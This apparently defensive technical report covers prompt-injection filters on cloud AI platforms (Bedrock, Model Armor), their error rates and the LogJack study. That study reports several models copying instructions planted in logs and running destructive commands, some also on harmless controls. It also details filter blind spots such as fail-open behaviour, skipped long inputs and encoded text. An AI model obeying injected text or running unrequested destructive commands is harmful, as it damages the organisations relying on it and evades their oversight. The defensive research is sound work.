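| Keep software libraries up to date | Yes, though no update removes the underlying weakness |
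| Attach a guardrail, which AWS suggests as a further help | Yes, but Amazon determines what the filter can recognise |

Limiting permissions is the most valuable measure. Testing must be ongoing, partly because the filter can change without the customer doing anything. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that in November 2025 Amazon upgraded how the Standard tier handles prompts containing code, and that existing configurations needed no changes. The upgrade was probably an improvement, but it made customers' earlier test results for such prompts out of date.

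For agents, Amazon also recommends a "pre-processing prompt", in which a language model first judges whether the user's input is safe. This check covers only what the user types, so it would miss the payment reference. It also belongs to the original Bedrock Agents service, which Amazon closed to new customers on 30 July 2026.

Amazon also advises customers to define in the system prompt what an agent can and cannot do. This takes little effort and probably prevents some mistakes, but it is not a security control. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and SANS, a security training organisation, now describe prompt instructions as suggestions and recommend denying access by default. A bank that does not want its assistant to move money should not give it a tool for making transfers.

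## Google Model Armor: filter thresholds, errors and limits

Model Armor is Google Cloud's filter for text sent to and generated by language models. It does much the same job as the filters in Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock, but it is a separate service that customers can also use with models on other companies' clouds. Google documents the filter's settings and limits in detail but describes improvements to it without giving error rates. The best available evidence on how often such filters fail comes from tests of other companies' products.

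### Templates and thresholds

An insurer might use Google's Gemini model in a chatbot that answers questions about claims. Model Armor checks each policyholder's message before it reaches Gemini, then checks Gemini's answer before the policyholder sees it. The insurer decides what to look for by creating a template, a saved set of filters and thresholds. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, a template can include filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks, harmful content such as hate speech, sensitive data such as credit card numbers, and links to malicious websites. Customers cannot turn off the filter for child sexual abuse material.

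Google recommends separate templates for prompts and responses because the two carry different risks. The prompt template would mainly screen for attacks, and the response template for leaked data and harmful or off-brand answers.

For prompt attacks, the insurer chooses one of three thresholds:

| Threshold | What the filter flags | False positive risk, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| High | Only near-certain violations | Very low |
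| Medium and above | Likely violations | Moderate |
| Low and above | Anything with a slight indication of a violation | High |

High is the strictest filter strength in Bedrock but the most lenient threshold in Model Armor, so a developer who moves an application from Amazon to Google and keeps the setting at High will weaken the filter.

Google's advice on thresholds is somewhat inconsistent. It suggests that Low and above may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can do serious harm. For a first deployment, however, it recommends Medium for this filter, or High in applications like Gemini Enterprise, to avoid false positives. One of its code samples combines Low and above with blocking, a setting that Google says to use with caution.

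Customers can also choose a version of the filter. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* says version 3, released in May 2026, brought "significantly reduced false positives" and better detection. Version 4, released in September, made minor fixes for reported false positives. Templates that use the "Stable" label move to new versions automatically. Templates that name a version keep it until Google retires it, which gives customers time to repeat their tests. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, versions 1 and 2 retire on 17 December 2026 in most regions.

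The insurer could also reduce false positives with exclusion rules, a preview feature from September 2026 that suppresses detections based on lists of phrases or patterns. For instance, it could list the phrase "please ignore my previous claim", which policyholders might often write but which resembles a prompt injection.

### Inspect-only and blocking modes

In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor records violations but lets the text through. In "inspect and block" mode, it also returns a verdict to block the text, which the service that called Model Armor has to enforce. Google recommends starting with inspect only, reading the logs, adjusting the thresholds and then switching to blocking. The customer must turn on Cloud Logging first, because inspect-only mode produces no logs without it.

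A customer can connect Model Armor to hosted Gemini models in two ways. The developer can name a template in each request, or an administrator can define floor settings, which apply to a whole project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources) even when a request names no template. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that turning on floor settings from the command line selects inspect only. Until the administrator changes that setting, Model Armor logs attacks but does not block them. If the customer sets up neither option and no other safety filters, the model's own training is the only protection against an attacker getting a harmful answer.

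Even in blocking mode, the platform skips the check and sends the prompt to Gemini if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. This behavior, called failing open, is reasonable for a chatbot that explains what a policy covers, because a short filter outage would otherwise take down the whole service, but it is a poor choice if the chatbot can approve payments. The insurer could instead have its own code call Model Armor directly and refuse to continue without a result.

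The insurer would also need to call Model Armor directly to screen documents. The connection to Gemini does not screen uploaded files such as PDFs, although Model Armor can extract and check the text of PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations. If policyholders upload repair invoices, the connection will miss an instruction inside an invoice, even if the template works perfectly on their messages.

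### Floor settings across an organisation

Floor settings are also meant to stop individual developers from using weak templates. A company can set a floor for the whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. Customers then cannot create or update a template less strict than the floor.

Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* says that Model Armor floor settings lower in the resource hierarchy take precedence over those above them. In Google's example, a folder's floor requires the malicious-link filter, and a project's floor requires the prompt-attack filter at medium confidence. Templates in that project must include the prompt-attack filter because the project's floor overrides the folder's. An administrator with the right permissions can also disable a project's inherited floor settings.

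A floor setting at organisation or folder level constrains templates but does not screen traffic. To screen calls to Gemini, a project needs its own floor setting, or each request must name a template. A template named in a request overrides the project's floor setting. This should be harmless if the template conforms to the floor setting. However, Model Armor checks conformity only when someone creates or changes a template, so a weak template that predates the floor setting could apparently remain in use.

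The insurer's security team should review old templates and restrict who can change floor settings. Since 21 October 2026, it has also been able to use organisation policies to require particular filters in all new or updated templates. Like floor settings, these policies don't cover an old template until someone edits it.

### What Model Armor does not check

Model Armor's most important limit is that it checks each prompt and response separately, without the conversation history. A policyholder's message that says "yes, do the same for the other account" is harmless in most conversations, but it could be the last step of an attack that began several messages earlier. The user-prompt check in Foundry has a similar limit. In November 2026, Amazon began previewing a filter that takes earlier turns into account. A Google customer could get a similar check by sending the recent conversation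 to Model Armor as a single text, but would pay to have the same messages checked repeatedly.

Judging each message alone also makes false positives more likely. *SoK* (2025) compared versions of the same filters that examined only the prompt with versions that examined the prompt and the model's answer together. Those that examined both had markedly lower false positive rates. This makes sense because an odd question followed by a refusal or a harmless answer needs no intervention. Model Armor checks the prompt and the answer separately, so it cannot use this information.

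Model Armor also does not decode text that is in a cipher or in formats such as Base64 or URL encoding. Microsoft's user-prompt check, by contrast, treats switching to encoded conversation as a class of attack. An insurer has little reason to accept encoded messages, so its application could reject them. A developer tool that routinely handles encoded text would need to decode it before calling Model Armor.

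Google Cloud limits the prompt-attack filter to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, up from 2,000 tokens in May 2025. If the filter finds no attack in a text above the limit, it reports "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". Code that looks only for a match would treat both results as a pass. Model Armor does not scan files over 4 megabytes. It is safer to split long documents and to treat a skipped check as a failed one.

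Google tested the prompt-attack filter in nine languages, including German, Japanese and Mandarin, and warns that results in others may vary. Image screening works only in the US and EU multi-regions and does not cover images embedded in files. Model Armor does not support audio or video, so the insurer would have to transcribe a voice message before checking it.

### How accurate prompt filters are

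In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested three filters with public weights on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect prompt injections, attempts to extract information, and harmless prompts.

| Filter | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.58 | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.68 | 46% | 7% |
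| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.69 | 49% | 6% |

"Attacks" here includes plainly harmful requests as well as attempts to manipulate the model. All three filters missed around half of them.

The study did not include Model Armor, so these figures are not estimates for it. They are averages in which each dataset counts equally, so 520 prompts from one collection of harmful requests weigh as much as 6,000 ordinary prompts from another. The insurer's users would send a very different mixture, so the averages do not predict how the three filters would do on live traffic. Some of the datasets also test abilities that a filter may not have, because a model trained to recognise requests for dangerous information may not detect an instruction in an email to change a delivery address.

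Related filters can score very differently depending on the test. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) compared 15 defences on about 22,000 prompts, a tenth of them malicious. Granite Guardian 3.0, an earlier and larger relative of the first filter in the table, detected 92% of the malicious prompts. The researchers work at IBM, which develops Granite Guardian, but the difference in results need not reflect bias. Their benchmark concentrated on jailbreaks and harmful requests, while five of Microsoft's datasets covered indirect injection or extraction.

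The benchmark also included a 2023 preview of Microsoft's jailbreak detection, which later became Prompt Shields. It caught only 26% of the malicious prompts, but 94% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. This result is too old to describe the current product, but it shows that a cautious filter can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

Zizzo and colleagues also found that small classifiers could perform comparably to much larger filters. One based on DeBERTa, a compact language model from 2020, detected 96% of attacks from the same collections it had trained on and 91% from new ones. However, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 98% to 53%, partly because the second test had far fewer attacks among its prompts. A random forest, a much simpler classifier that counted words, detected 62% of attacks from the original collections and 40% from the new ones.

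Filters have improved since then, at least on narrow tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small, fast models on 150 attacks and 150 harmless prompts. With thresholds set to allow a 1% false positive rate, three of the five larger models detected 96% to 99% of attacks, and the other two detected about 80%. The default threshold worked poorly for the smallest models, one of which missed 89% of attacks. According to the study, attackers who adapt to a fixed filter can still get past it.

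*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that some, including Google's ShieldGemma models, flagged too much harmless text, while others, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, missed too much harmful text. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced filters, misclassified about 9% of harmful prompts and about 9% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma is a separate product from Model Armor, so its result is only weak evidence of how Model Armor performs.

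### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks usually contain many attacks, but a live service may see very few. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and uses a filter with the rates measured for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. It detects 51% of the attacks and flags 6% of harmless requests:

attacks caught = 100 × 0.51 = 51

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.06 = 59,994

Of 60,045 flagged requests, 51 are attacks, or about one in 1,177. The filter misses the other 49.

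Accuracy is misleading here. The filter is right on about 94% of these requests, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99% of them and catch no attacks.

More generally, if a is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are real attacks = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f).

When attacks are rare, a detector's false positive rate matters much more than its detection rate. If 100 out of a million requests were attacks, a detector that caught all 100 but had a 6% false positive rate would also raise nearly 60,000 false alarms.

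The same calculation gives the following results for other filters. The false positive rates for the two filters from the IBM benchmark are calculated from its published figures.

| Filter and source of the rates | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, Faulkner and colleagues | 51 | 59,994 | 0.08% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, Zizzo and colleagues | 92 | About 36,000 | 0.3% |
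| Microsoft's 2023 preview, Zizzo and colleagues | 26 | About 1,850 | 1.4% |
| A filter with 96% detection at a 1% false positive rate, as in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* | 96 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the benchmark, 94% of the Microsoft preview's flags were correct. Here only 1.4% would be, solely because attacks make up a much smaller share of the inputs. The rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the filters.

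It takes a large test to show that a filter's false positive rate is low enough. For half of the flags to be real attacks, the first filter's rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.005%. Several models in the 2026 test flagged none of the 150 harmless prompts, but their true rate could still be as high as 2.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate the insurer would get about 24,000 false alarms. To show by the same method that the rate is below 0.005%, the insurer would need to test more than 70,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm.

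### Choosing between blocking and logging

If the insurer blocked everything the first filter flagged, it would turn away almost 60,000 honest requests to stop 51 attacks. If it only logged the flagged requests, the 51 attacks would go through, and someone would need about 1,000 hours to read all 60,045 entries at one minute each. The log would still be useful for investigating an attack afterwards and for tuning the filter.

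The choice between blocking and logging should therefore depend on what an attack could do and how easily a wrongly blocked user could recover. Logging is probably enough for a chatbot that only explains insurance policies, because an attacker gains little. Blocking is sensible before a change to the bank account that receives a payout, because the policyholder can telephone instead.

The insurer could also respond to a flagged message by removing the chatbot's access to payment tools for the rest of the conversation, while letting it keep answering general questions. Most of the 59,994 honest requests would then get a normal answer. The insurer would have to build this itself, since Model Armor offers only the two modes.

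Putting the filter where attacks are more common also helps. If one request in ten were an attack, the first filter would catch 51,000 of 100,000 attacks and raise 54,000 false alarms in a million requests, so nearly half of its flags would be right. Attachments from unknown senders might come closer to that rate of attacks than messages from logged-in customers.

Google's advice to begin in inspect-only mode is good, but its log is mainly useful for finding false positives, because missed attacks are not recorded as violations. To estimate the detection rate, the insurer has to send known attacks through the finished application, preferably ones that match its own risks, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to approve a claim.

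### Why cloud providers often cannot measure their own filters

Checking whether a filter made the right decision usually requires someone to read the prompt. A cloud provider sees the traffic of all its customers, but privacy terms may forbid reading it. Many business customers choose services that retain nothing or keep the provider's staff away from their data. Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it unless the customer turns on logging, so Google has no stored copy to check afterwards.

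Faulkner and colleagues tried to estimate a filter's errors without any person reading the traffic. Their method trains a second model to judge the filter:

1. Run the filter on public datasets in which every prompt already has a label, safe or unsafe.
2. Record whether each of the filter's decisions was correct.
3. Use these records to teach a second model to recognise the decisions that the filter tends to get wrong.
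4. Let the second model read live prompts and the filter's decisions, and estimate the chance that each decision is correct.

In symbols, the second model estimates

c = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ),

where x is the prompt, ŷ the filter's decision and y the correct label, which nobody knows for live traffic.

The researchers tested whether this works on unfamiliar prompts by holding out each of the 13 datasets in turn and training on the other 12. The best results came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with ten labelled examples in its prompt. Assuming that the filter Granite Guardian was always right would be correct for 58% of its decisions, while GPT-5.4 judged 84% of them correctly. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the corresponding figures were 69% and 83%.

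With Granite Guardian, the method's two most widely successful GPT-5.4 versions improved on 11 of the 13 datasets, but not on the one made up entirely of harmless prompts. This matters because nearly all the prompts a live service receives are harmless.

Smaller models trained for the task could also give a probability for each decision, but those probabilities were unreliable. Even the best combination's average confidence was about 20 percentage points away from its actual accuracy, so Microsoft could not add up the probabilities to estimate a filter's overall error rate. The models were better at ranking decisions by trustworthiness. If the cloud provider tolerated errors in 15% of the decisions it accepted automatically, it could accept between 37.5% and 52% of all decisions, depending on the filter, and send the rest to a slower, more capable check.

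Some customers do not allow even another model to read their prompts. For this case, the researchers tested a "fingerprint" of each prompt. To make it, software removes personal information, converts the text into 3,072 numbers, keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, and adds random noise. This protects the text but discards most of the information the second model needs. Using the fingerprint was three percentage points better than trusting the filter for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, less than one point better for Granite Guardian, and slightly worse for Qwen3Guard.

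The researchers recommend their method for ranking decisions, not for measuring a filter's overall accuracy. They used open filters as stand-ins for commercial ones, so the study does not show how often Prompt Shields is wrong. Customers who need an error rate still have to measure it themselves, and they are often the only ones allowed to read the prompts.

### Abuse monitoring of accounts

Cloud providers also look for misuse across many requests from the same account, which can reveal a pattern that a filter misses when it checks each message alone. This monitoring mainly enforces the provider's terms and does not replace protection for the customer's application. If one policyholder repeatedly tries to extract dangerous information from the insurer's chatbot, the provider may regard the insurer's account as the source.

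Amazon has changed its approach during 2026. In April, AWS described its monitoring on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers. Classifiers sorted content by type of harm, and Amazon used their results to look for recurring violations. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later launched on Bedrock, AWS told customers that Anthropic required human review and 30 days' retention of prompts and answers.

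By November, the rules differed by model. AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. A stricter rule for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 covers all traffic, but customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt until 31 December 2026. AWS warns that it may still keep data for safety review when a request sets "store" to false, and that guaranteed zero retention requires a separate setting.

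Microsoft's automated review does not store prompts. Employees need a manager's approval to access flagged prompts, and for services in the European Economic Area, these reviewers are located there. Customers with sensitive data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends storage and human review. Microsoft says that automated review may continue and that, if a customer's traffic shows severe or repeated abuse, it may limit the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on.

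Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. A false alarm can lead to an account suspension, which stops the application for all its users. Customers who choose more privacy should therefore keep their own records of which user sent which request, so they can answer the cloud provider's questions and remove an abusive user themselves. They also need to monitor the account's contact address, because Amazon sends its questions there.

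Measures against abuse can put customers at risk. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, sent instructions to AI agents in error messages. A developer's agent was using the company's command-line tool to make ordinary queries about cloud resources. Some replies included requests for information that wasn't needed to answer the queries: the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

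Alibaba Cloud confirmed sending such a prompt and described it as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It said it would no longer return countermeasures as prompts. The explanation does not fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request with the tool's identifying text triggered the prompt. However, earlier heavy use may have caused the account to be flagged. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour. There is no evidence that any agent disclosed the information.

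The incident involved Alibaba's general cloud services rather than a hosted model, but the messages were a form of indirect prompt injection from the cloud provider's own systems. A valid security certificate would have confirmed where the messages came from, but not that their instructions were safe to follow. Customers who trust their cloud provider enough to exempt its responses from screening would have let these messages reach the agent.

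## An agent that reads cloud logs: limiting what an injected instruction can do

Some organisations let an agent built on a hosted model investigate faults in their cloud systems. The agent reads logs, the records software keeps of its activity and errors, and may then run commands to repair the fault. Logs often contain text from strangers, because an application that fails on a user's input typically copies that input into its error message. A stranger can therefore plant an instruction for the agent in the logs without access to the organisation's cloud account.

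Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let attackers inject instructions through log text into Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often eight hosted models carry out such instructions and whether the cloud providers' filters detect them. Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently.

### How the experiment worked

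Shah wrote 42 pieces of log text and stored them in real AWS services among realistic entries. Ten were harmless controls, such as ordinary errors and reports of incidents that staff had already resolved. The other 32 contained a planted instruction to widen an account's permissions, send data out, change settings, create resources or run a program of the attacker's choice (remote code execution). Some used blunt phrases like "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", some looked like repair advice and cited made-up procedure numbers, and some split a command across several lines.

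The models ran on Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. Each model had three tools for reading cloud data and two for running commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so they did no damage, and it ended a run at the first dangerous command.

Shah used three system prompts:

- The "active" prompt told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
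- The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
- The "encouraged" prompt told it to execute a fix directly once it had found one.

Each model processed each text five times under each prompt, for a total of 5,040 runs. The main measure is the hijack rate, the share of runs with a planted instruction in which the model's first dangerous command copied the planted command word for word.

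### What the models did

| Model | Hijack rate, active prompt | Hijack rate, passive prompt | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Model recognised the injection, active prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 10% |
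| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

Six of the eight models ran remote-code commands under the active prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 29 of 30 runs, and the two Claude models never did. The encouraged prompt, which pushed models to act, raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28 but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19.

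The disguised instructions were harder to resist. GPT-4o resisted one blunt instruction in all five runs, but in another five it always obeyed one that cited a fake procedure. Devstral justified a planted change to permissions by saying that the logs documented the solution. A human engineer might reason the same way, since real logs and incident reports contain repair advice.

Models that recognised an attack did not always behave safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest, which changed a production setting. Claude Sonnet never copied a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of runs. Shah attributes such commands to the influence of the planted text. The controls support this for Sonnet, which ran no dangerous commands on them, but not for Claude Opus, which ran dangerous commands on 18% of the controls,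 slightly more often than on the attacks. Llama did so on 44% of the controls, so either model could harm a company without any attacker.

The passive prompt worked surprisingly well for a single added instruction, but depending on it would be risky. Llama still obeyed the attacker in nearly a third of runs, and Shah's planted texts were fixed in advance, so none was written to persuade a model to ignore this restriction.

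The percentages are less precise than Shah's confidence intervals imply, because the intervals treat all 160 attack runs per model as independent. The runs are 32 texts repeated five times, and GPT-4o's results suggest that repetitions of the same text tend to end the same way. The texts also all came from one person. The highest and lowest rankings are probably right, but the gap between Devstral and Kimi may not reflect a real difference.

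### What the cloud filters caught

Shah sent the same log text to filters from Microsoft and Google and to a small open classifier from the security company ProtectAI. The filters recorded their results without blocking anything.

| Filter | Planted instructions detected |
|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 1 of 32 |
| Google Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 1 of 32, plus one false alarm on a control |
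| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No result, because it does not inspect tool results |

The injected instruction that Prompt Shields caught contained "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". According to Shah, all the filters detected the same instructions without the surrounding log. The timestamps, service names and error messages apparently make an instruction look like routine operational text. A company could therefore try extracting each log message and sending it to a filter on its own. Shah did not test this as a defence, and it would require many more calls to the filter.

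These results may not reflect current detection rates, because Google released two new versions of Model Armor's filter after the test. Shah does not give the Model Armor threshold or say which of Microsoft's two checks examined the logs, and only the document check is meant for third-party text. Even without these problems, a result of zero out of 32 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11%. But a company that relied on either filter in April would have had almost no protection against these texts.

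Checking the model's proposed commands worked better, because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns. Shah calls this a partial success but does not report how often it worked.

Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google replied that such bypasses are "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Customers should not expect a cloud provider to treat a missed injection as a fault it must fix.

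AWS's advice for agents has a related weakness. AWS tells customers to use Bedrock Guardrails on every model call and calls the prompt-attack filter "an essential requirement", though it also says systems should not rely on prompts and guardrails alone. However, it treats user input as the main route of attack, while Shah's logs reached the model as tool results, which a guardrail on the model call does not check. AWS also recommends removing phrases that tell the model to ignore its directives, but the disguised instructions did not need such phrases.

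### Resistance trained into the model

When a filter misses an injected instruction, the model may still decline to follow it. Developers attack their own models to train this behavior. Google DeepMind (2025) used automated attacks to generate realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. It found no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

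The early gains were partial. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, an adaptive attack that keeps refining its promising attempts succeeded in 99.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

Recent models resist injected instructions much better, although the evidence developers publish varies widely. The most detailed figures are Anthropic's, for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2. The security company Gray Swan tested it with 1,804 attacks that had worked on several other models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the attacker's success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

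Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also reports tests designed to be harder. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacking software had trained on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. In the browser test, attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model and got ten attempts at each scenario.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
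|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and it calls this combination auto mode. Anthropic thinks the coding tests favour the attacker far more than reality does, since a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks discovery with every attempt. That is a fair reason not to treat 56.87% as a forecast. The tests still show that a determined attacker can find a working instruction for almost every coding task, even with the probes on.

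The model that answers a request may not be the one the customer selected. When one of Anthropic's classifiers suspects that a request involves hacking, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier may have passed on the more dangerous ones. A debugging agent routinely handles permissions and shell commands, so it could plausibly trigger the same switch.

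Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card.

OpenAI's closest published rates are for the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, the kind that matter for logs, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol. VentureBeat found no injection results published by Google for its Gemini 3.x models.

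Customers cannot rank the companies by these figures because each set of tests used different attacks and tasks. The same model can score very differently from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 8.8% of Shah's planted instructions but none in one of Anthropic's coding tests. VentureBeat reports that when the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

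A good score on one test may also not carry over to a later one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's later test with 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. The protection therefore depended partly on Anthropic's product, and a company that builds its own agent on the model's API may not get the same probes and action checks.

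### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 1%, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
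|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula tends to overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts at a hard task add little. Still, a company that saw only the 4.7% figure would badly underestimate its risk.

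An attacker can easily make repeated attempts to inject instructions through logs. Suppose an online ticket seller uses a debugging agent and logs every failed booking from its checkout page. An attacker can submit hundreds of faulty bookings, each with a differently worded instruction. The agent will read only some of them, when an engineer asks it to investigate, but the attacker loses nothing by waiting. A log full of strange bookings may, however, alert the engineer.

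An attacker can also attack many companies once each instead of one company many times. At a success rate of 1%, an instruction that reaches 1,000 agents would hijack ten of them on average. In practice, the same instruction may work on nearly all agents that use a vulnerable model and fail on the others.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats a 1% attack rate for Anthropic's browser extension as a meaningful risk. That is also the right way to see a 1% rate for an agent that can change a company's cloud account.

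### Planning for the model to fail

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. SC Media gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
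8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's list of LLM risks if OWASP counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says that security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This may be true, but low counts could also mean that attackers have easier methods or that victims don't recognise what happened. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than measured harm.

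Regardless of the ranking, OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's "instruction boundary", the separation between instructions it should follow and text it should only read. The application should therefore limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is the failure to set such limits. Coker attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

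#### Least privilege

The ticket seller first decides what the agent's account may do. Shah points out that an agent limited to reading logs and describing resources cannot widen permissions or run an attacker's program, whatever the log contains. The cloud's permission system enforces this limit.

A read-only agent still carries some risk. It may include passwords or customer data in a report that the wrong person sees. It may also repeat the planted advice to the engineer, who then carries out the attack by hand. The agent should therefore have access only to the logs it needs, and its report should show which recommendations come from log text.

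If the agent has to make repairs, narrow tools are safer than a general one. Shah's agents could submit any shell command. The ticket seller could instead provide a tool that can only restart one of five named services. An attacker could then cause an unnecessary restart, which is far less serious than gaining control of the account. A list of allowed actions is also easier to get right than a list of forbidden commands. Shah classified commands by matching them against forbidden patterns and admits that these patterns are brittle.

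#### Approval for risky actions

For the remaining actions, Shah suggests approving reads automatically, blocking shell commands and changes to permissions, and asking a person before any other change. Ordinary software applies these rules after the model proposes an action, so the software doesn't have to recognise the injection.

Approval offers less protection if the engineer sees only the command and the model's explanation. At three in the morning, an engineer may well approve a change that the model says "follows the standard procedure". The approval request should also show where the model got the command. In Shah's hijacked runs, the dangerous command was an exact copy of log text, so the application could compare each proposed command with what the agent had read and warn the engineer about a match. This check would miss altered copies, such as the one that Gemini ran after removing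 the web address.

Anthropic automates part of this decision. In auto mode, the default in its coding agent Claude Code, a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. A person has to answer fewer questions, but this classifier can also make mistakes. The ticket seller could use one for routine changes and still require a person to approve anything that affects payments.

#### Blocked outbound addresses

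Many attacks need a connection to the attacker's computer, either to fetch a program or to send stolen data. The ticket seller can run the agent in an environment whose network rules allow connections only to the cloud services it uses. A command to download something from elsewhere then fails, even if the model issues it and an engineer approves it. OWASP recommends sandboxing a model to restrict its access to networks, internal services and other interfaces.

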